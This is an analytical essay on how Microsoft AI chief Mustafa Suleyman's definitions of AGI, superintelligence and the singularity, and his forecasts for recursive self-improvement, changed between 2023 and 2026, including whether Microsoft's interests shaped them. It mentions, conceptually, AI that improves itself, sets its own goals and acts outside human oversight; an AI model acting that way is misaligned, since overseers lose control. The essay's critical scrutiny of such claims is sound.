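In November 2026, after AI systems helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, Suleyman warned that the industry was "crossing a threshold". He was concerned about AI that improves AI. Eleven months earlier, he had seen no indication of this and had estimated that it was up to five or ten years away.

He didn't announce a pause in any Microsoft project. This doesn't necessarily break his promise to Bloomberg, which covers only systems that might escape control. A proof by a rival's model isn't evidence that Microsoft's own models could escape control, and he could argue that stopping work on a weaker model would make nobody safer. But Microsoft could make the same arguments at every stage. As long as the company alone decides which systems might escape control, and hasn't published the level of ability at which it would stop, outsiders can't tell whether it has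 kept the promise or the promise never applied.

Suleyman has asked laboratories to work together as well as to restrain themselves individually. When the code came out, he said it was "clearly now time to coordinate among the labs" and suggested that everybody "take a breath". He told Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief*, that coordination would require laboratories to disclose to "responsible third parties" how capable their models are. This proposal is more definite than the open discussion he proposed in 2025, because an outside evaluator could compare the disclosures with the models.

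He was more hesitant about the details. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just promised independent evaluators permanent access to his company, on the same terms as employees. Suleyman said that people had discussed such arrangements for years and listed the remaining obstacles, including finding a neutral evaluator, agreeing on what the job would involve and working out the specifics with regulators. He declined to say whether Microsoft would join a safety pact that OpenAI's Sam Altman had hinted at.

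Some of these obstacles are real. Competitors that agree to slow down together could break American antitrust law, and AI executives have suggested they would need the government's consent. Herrera reported that President Trump had just dismissed the warnings about AI as exaggerated, so the government's consent looked unlikely. But Microsoft doesn't need a pact to disclose what its own models can do. It could give an outside evaluator access to the new base model, say how close the model is to each of Suleyman's three capabilities, and publish which result would make it stop.

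## How his meanings of AGI and superintelligence have changed

In June 2026 Suleyman told Decoder that superintelligence was "just around the corner" and that the singularity was "decades away". Seven months earlier he had described superintelligence as a system that can keep improving itself, which is nearly what he now means by the singularity. So whether his June forecast means that self-improving AI is close depends on which of his definitions we use.

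| When | AGI | Superintelligence | Where self-improvement fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | A distant possibility that distracts people | Speculative, and hardly distinct from AGI | A separate danger, about ten years away |
| December 2024 | A general learner that can also do physical work | A term he avoids | The singularity |
| Essay, 6 November 2025 | AI that matches people at all tasks | AI that goes far beyond people and probably keeps improving | Superintelligence |
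| Podcast, November 2025 | A stage before superintelligence | AI that improves itself, sets its own goals and acts outside human control | Superintelligence |
| December 2025 | No definition | AI that beats all humans combined at all tasks | One of three risky abilities |
| June 2026 | AI as good as most people at most things | AI that is far better than people at many tasks and discovers new knowledge | The singularity |

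### From a distraction to a goal

In 2023 Suleyman complained about how much people talked about AGI more than he defined it. Language Log quotes Bloomberg's report that he saw "a misplaced focus" on a distant possibility. In his column that year, *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*, he treated AGI and superintelligence as a single speculative threat.

In September 2023 he described the danger more precisely to Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He was worried about autonomy, including a model's ability to set its own goals, and about recursive self-improvement, in which a model rewrites its own code and retrains itself. He saw no sign of a runaway "intelligence explosion" and thought it was about ten years off. The estimate was rough. He sorts the future into short term, medium term and "very far out", which for him starts at 20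 years, and by ten years he meant the medium term. He added that Inflection was working on neither ability and was "not an AGI company".

By December 2024 Suleyman had defined AGI as "a general-purpose learning system" that could perform well in any setting where a human can learn, including physical labour. He distinguished it from the singularity, which he described as a system that improves itself exponentially and far surpasses human intelligence. He told The Verge that he shied away from the term "artificial superintelligence" and would rather build useful companions than pursue a "theoretical" quest.

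Eleven months later he was leading a superintelligence team. In his essay, Suleyman argued that a superintelligence could learn how to get better at learning, and "would therefore likely continue improving". Later in the essay he dropped the "likely" and wrote that this kind of superintelligence "can continuously improve itself", and that people would therefore have to keep containing and aligning it forever.

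He went further on the podcast Silicon Valley Girl, where he described superintelligence as AI that improves itself, sets its own goals and acts beyond human oversight, and called it an "anti-goal". Storyboard18's *Microsoft AI Chief warns Superintelligence may become too powerful* (2025) covered the remark on 17 November, eleven days after the essay. He therefore launched a team to build superintelligence and called superintelligence something to avoid within the same fortnight. NDTV Profit repeated the remark in January 2026, but its report is not evidence that his view hardened over the winter.

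The word "humanist" is supposed to reconcile the two, since the team is meant to build only the controllable kind. But under the podcast definition, a humanist superintelligence is a contradiction in terms, because a system can't be both under human control and outside it.

In December 2025, Suleyman gave Bloomberg a different definition, saying that superintelligence "in the industry today" means AI that can learn any new task and outperform all humans combined. That is much harder than outperforming each human separately. An AI might draft a better contract than any lawyer and still know less than all lawyers combined. Yet in the same interview he agreed that the first uses of superintelligence would probably be in medicine, and his example was a diagnostic system that Microsoft had already built.

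At the end of the June interview, Nilay Patel asked Suleyman for tight definitions, and he described three levels, of which AGI is the lowest. A superintelligence can "dramatically exceed" human performance at many tasks and discover new knowledge by itself, as a scientist does. The singularity comes "way beyond that", when a superintelligence improves itself at an ever faster rate. He called this idea "a little bit too wacky for my taste".

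Suleyman no longer included self-improvement in his definition of superintelligence, as he had in 2025, and he added scientific discovery. It is unclear whether a superintelligence still had to be good at everything. He said that it would be "not just at parity" with people on all tasks but far ahead on many. Read strictly, this means that it must at least match people at every task. An AI that could prove theorems but couldn't load a dishwasher would fail this strict reading but might pass a looser one. Which reading is used makes a big difference to when superintelligence would arrive, since robotics was his main reason for doubting in 2024 that AGI was close.

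### What moving self-improvement does to the forecasts

Suleyman's two statements are consistent on the June ladder, where superintelligence arrives soon but takes decades more to start improving itself beyond recognition. They conflict under the November definition, because a system that can continuously improve itself would arrive soon, while a superintelligence that improves itself would be decades away.

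He could still defend both statements, because self-improvement doesn't have to run away. Imagine an AI whose first round of self-improvement raises its score on some scale by 10 points, with each later round adding half as much as the one before. The total gain is

10 + 5 + 2.5 + … = 20 points,

and it never goes above that, however many rounds there are. If each round instead adds 1.2 times as much as the last, the first ten rounds add about 260 points and the next ten add about 1,600. Suleyman could say that the superintelligence in his essay is on the slowing path and that the singularity needs the accelerating one. But he hasn't made this argument, and in the essay he expected superintelligence to go far beyond human performance at "all conceivable activities", which doesn't sound like levelling off.

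His dates for self-improvement are also hard to line up:

| When he said it | What he expected | Date this implies |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | A serious risk of runaway self-improvement | About 2033 |
| December 2025 | AI starts to improve its own code, set its own goals and act autonomously | By December 2030, or perhaps December 2035 |
| June 2026 | The singularity | June 2046 at the earliest, if "decades" means at least two |

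The 2023 and 2026 dates aren't strictly comparable. In 2023 he was discussing when the risk might be high enough to justify slowing down, and he gave it a "nontrivial" probability over ten years. Someone could think there is a 10% chance of runaway AI by 2033 and still put the most likely date after 2046.

Suleyman's forecasts of December 2025 and June 2026 together imply that AI will start improving its own code by 2035 at the latest, but that the singularity will come no earlier than 2046, after more than ten years of self-improvement. This could well be right, because training a large model takes months and building a chip factory takes years, and an AI that writes better code may still have to wait for both. But much of the case for staying calm about superintelligence depends on that slow decade, and Suleyman simply assumes it. His November 2026 warning about AI that improves AI makes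 the assumption even bigger, because if the slow period has already begun, it would have to last almost 20 years.

Moving self-improvement to the highest level of AI also makes superintelligence sound much safer. In the 2025 essay, Suleyman said nobody knew how to control a superintelligence, in large part because it would constantly improve itself. In June 2026, he described superintelligence as an AI scientist that might invent new materials, and he put the more frightening stage of self-improvement decades away.

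An AI doesn't need to improve itself to be dangerous, however. The historian Yuval Noah Harari described one such danger in a conversation with Suleyman, published on 18 November 2026 as The Humanist Review's *On the Eve of Abundance* (2026). The Humanist Review is Microsoft's magazine about AI. According to the Romanian news report *Distrugerea omenirii de către AI va veni fără a ucide o singură* (2026), Harari fears that within five, ten or twenty years AI could create systems of finance and government that no human understands. He compared people to cows, whose lives depend on bond markets they don't know exist. This would take an AI far better than people at finance, which Suleyman's ladder places at superintelligence, well before the singularity. (The two men recorded the conversation in August, so it can't show whether the proof of the Riemann hypothesis changed Suleyman's definitions.)

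The ladder also leaves out who sets the AI's goals. "By itself" could describe an AI that a chemist asks for a better battery, or one that decides on its own to study batteries. In November 2025, Suleyman used this difference to distinguish the superintelligence he wanted from the one he called an anti-goal. In June he still wanted AI to be controllable, but he no longer treated independence from humans as part of the definition of superintelligence. This is arguably an improvement, because a definition based on ability allows for a superintelligence that people control.

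### "Very far" and "just around the corner"

Even within the June interview, Suleyman's statements about how close superintelligence is are hard to reconcile. While explaining why Microsoft couldn't depend on OpenAI's models forever, he said that superintelligence was just around the corner. Later, when Patel asked whether language models could lead to AGI or superintelligence, he said that human-level performance at most tasks was "still very far from superintelligence". Human-level performance at most tasks is his definition of AGI, which he expected by about 2030, so he was placing superintelligence far beyond something that hadn't yet arrived.

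Perhaps he meant far in ability rather than in time. He expects computing power to grow a thousandfold in about three years. If AGI arrives in 2030 and superintelligence requires another thousandfold increase at the same pace, superintelligence would arrive around 2033. He also uses words like "soon" loosely. In July 2025 he told the Wall Street Journal's Tim Higgins, "Soon to me is sometime in the next 10 years" (*The AI Exec Who Isn't Trying to Become God*, reprinted in Hindustan Times). By that standard, "just around the corner" could mean any time up to June 2036.

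This doesn't deal with the breakthroughs that he thought AI still needed. If he doesn't know whether language models can lead to "full superintelligence", as he put it to Patel, he can't know that it is very near. The word "full" may reconcile the two claims if he expects a partial superintelligence soon and a complete one later, but his stages of AI don't include a partial one.

A few minutes before the ladder, he also defined superintelligence to Patel as a general-purpose learner that can "immediately understand a brand new domain". An AI that outperformed every chemist but needed months of training to learn law would not meet this definition, though it might count as superintelligent on a loose reading of the ladder.

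The second definition is also close to what he called AGI in 2024, except that the AI now has to understand the new subject immediately. If he has moved general learning from his definition of AGI to that of superintelligence, then his old AGI forecast, with a window from December 2027 to December 2034, may have been for something close to what he now calls superintelligence. Saying that superintelligence is "just around the corner" would then be much less startling, because it would be roughly the same forecast.

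### Did he have the ladder all along?

Suleyman may have had the same milestones in mind throughout. In both December 2024 and June 2026, he associated recursive self-improvement with the singularity and treated AGI as much more modest. Both the essay and the podcast also placed AGI before superintelligence.

Some of the awkward definitions from 2025 weren't quite his own either. He wrote that AGI "is often seen as" matching people at all tasks, and he told Bloomberg what superintelligence meant in the industry. He may have been describing other companies' goal in order to reject it. Patel then got him to say what he meant himself.

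This explains the beginning and end of the period well, but not the middle. Storyboard18 reports the self-improving, self-directed definition as Suleyman's own. Over the next seven months, his definition of superintelligence went from beating everyone at everything to being far ahead at many tasks. His definition of AGI also changed, from a system that could learn physical labour to one as good as most people at most things. He may always have had a ladder, but he has moved superintelligence up and down it, and that is what he says is just around the corner.

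### Did better models change his mind?

AI improved a lot between December 2024 and June 2026, especially at coding. Someone who had thought superintelligence was theoretical could reasonably have concluded from this that it was close. Such a change of mind would also fit Suleyman's shorter forecast for office work.

Faster progress in AI explains Suleyman's dates much better than his definitions. Better models don't justify dropping self-improvement from the definition of superintelligence. If faster progress had changed his mind, we would also expect him to predict an earlier singularity, but he went from worrying about runaway AI within about ten years to placing it decades away.

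A more careful version of this explanation is that he came to see progress as smooth, as he described it to Patel. If AI improves steadily as companies add computing power, it makes sense to expect human-level AI fairly soon and to doubt that a sudden explosion will follow. This would account for both the shorter forecasts and the more distant singularity.

But he would have had to reach this view after the November essay, and in June he told Decoder that his beliefs hadn't changed in six months. Patel had asked whether public hostility had changed the way he talked about AI, and he mostly discussed surveillance, concentrated power and healthcare, so he may not have been thinking about definitions. In a December 2025 interview with Bloomberg, he called it inevitable that machines would be better than people at most work within "20 or 30 years", though he thought it might happen much sooner.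 That was an outer limit rather than a best guess, but a distant one for somebody who would call superintelligence imminent six months later.

### Did Microsoft's interests change the message?

Suleyman's public statements match what his employers were doing quite closely:

| Date | What his employer was doing | What he said |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Inflection AI was building a personal assistant | Inflection isn't trying to build a superintelligence |
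| December 2024 | Microsoft's contract barred it from AGI research | Superintelligence is a "theoretical" quest |
| July 2025 | Microsoft was renegotiating the contract | AGI will come within ten years, but he prefers "humanist superintelligence" |
| November 2025 | Microsoft had won the right to pursue AGI | Humanist superintelligence is the goal |
| June 2026 | Microsoft was paying to train its own frontier models | Superintelligence is "just around the corner" |

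While his company wasn't building superintelligence, he played it down. Once Microsoft had the right to build it, he started to promote it.

The change also fit Microsoft's incentives. Under the old contract, Microsoft stood to lose rights when AGI arrived, so in December 2024 it suited the company for AGI to be several years away. In June 2026, the prospect of imminent superintelligence helped justify the cost of training models that Microsoft could otherwise license from OpenAI. Higgins pointed out in 2025 that excitement about superintelligence helps companies attract investors and researchers.

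This explanation has several problems. Suleyman was already using the phrase "humanist superintelligence" in July 2025, three months before the new contract, although by then Microsoft had privately decided to invest in frontier models. He also gave Wiblin much the same warning about autonomy and self-improvement in 2023, before he joined Microsoft, as he gave Bloomberg in 2025. If he had only wanted to protect Microsoft's contract in December 2024, he could have said that AGI was 20 years away instead of five to seven. And Microsoft's rights depended on the date of AGI, so the contract gave him no obvious reason to move self-improvement from superintelligence to the singularity.

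His message could also have changed without his beliefs changing. He told Bloomberg that the prospect of Microsoft developing its own AI was "a big part of me joining the company". If he remembers this correctly, he already had that ambition in December 2024, when he was publicly dismissing the quest for superintelligence, and the contract influenced his public statements more than his beliefs.

### Why his words can't prove his motives

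People tend to take jobs at companies whose plans they like, so even a completely sincere executive will often agree with his employer. Some invented numbers show how much this weakens the evidence. Say that an executive who tailors his message would match his employer this closely 95% of the time, and a sincere one 70% of the time. If we start out thinking that both are equally likely, the match raises the chance that he is tailoring his message to

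0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.70) ≈ 58%.

If a sincere executive would match only 30% of the time, the answer is 76%. Outsiders don't know which figure is closer for Suleyman, who helped choose both jobs and helped change the plans at Microsoft.

Bloomberg's interviewer suggested that Suleyman sounded more relaxed about regulation than he had in 2023 and asked if that was "because of where you are". He said no, but his denial is weak evidence because he would have said the same even if it were true.

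Private records are better evidence than public statements. In a message disclosed in the trial between Elon Musk and OpenAI, Nadella wrote that he didn't want Microsoft to become Intel while OpenAI became Microsoft. He was worried about supplying a component that OpenAI could replace while OpenAI kept most of the value. The message explains a lot about why Microsoft wanted its own models. No comparable record about Suleyman's definitions seems to be public.

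For now, the most likely explanation is that Suleyman chose a frightening definition of superintelligence in November 2025 because he was describing what Microsoft would refuse to build, and a milder one in June 2026 because he was describing what his team was working towards. He could have done this without being dishonest or changing his mind, but the shift makes his dates unreliable. An interviewer could clear up a lot by asking when he expects the self-improving system described in his own essay. If he thinks it is decades away, the superintelligence he expects soon is much more modest than the one he warned about.
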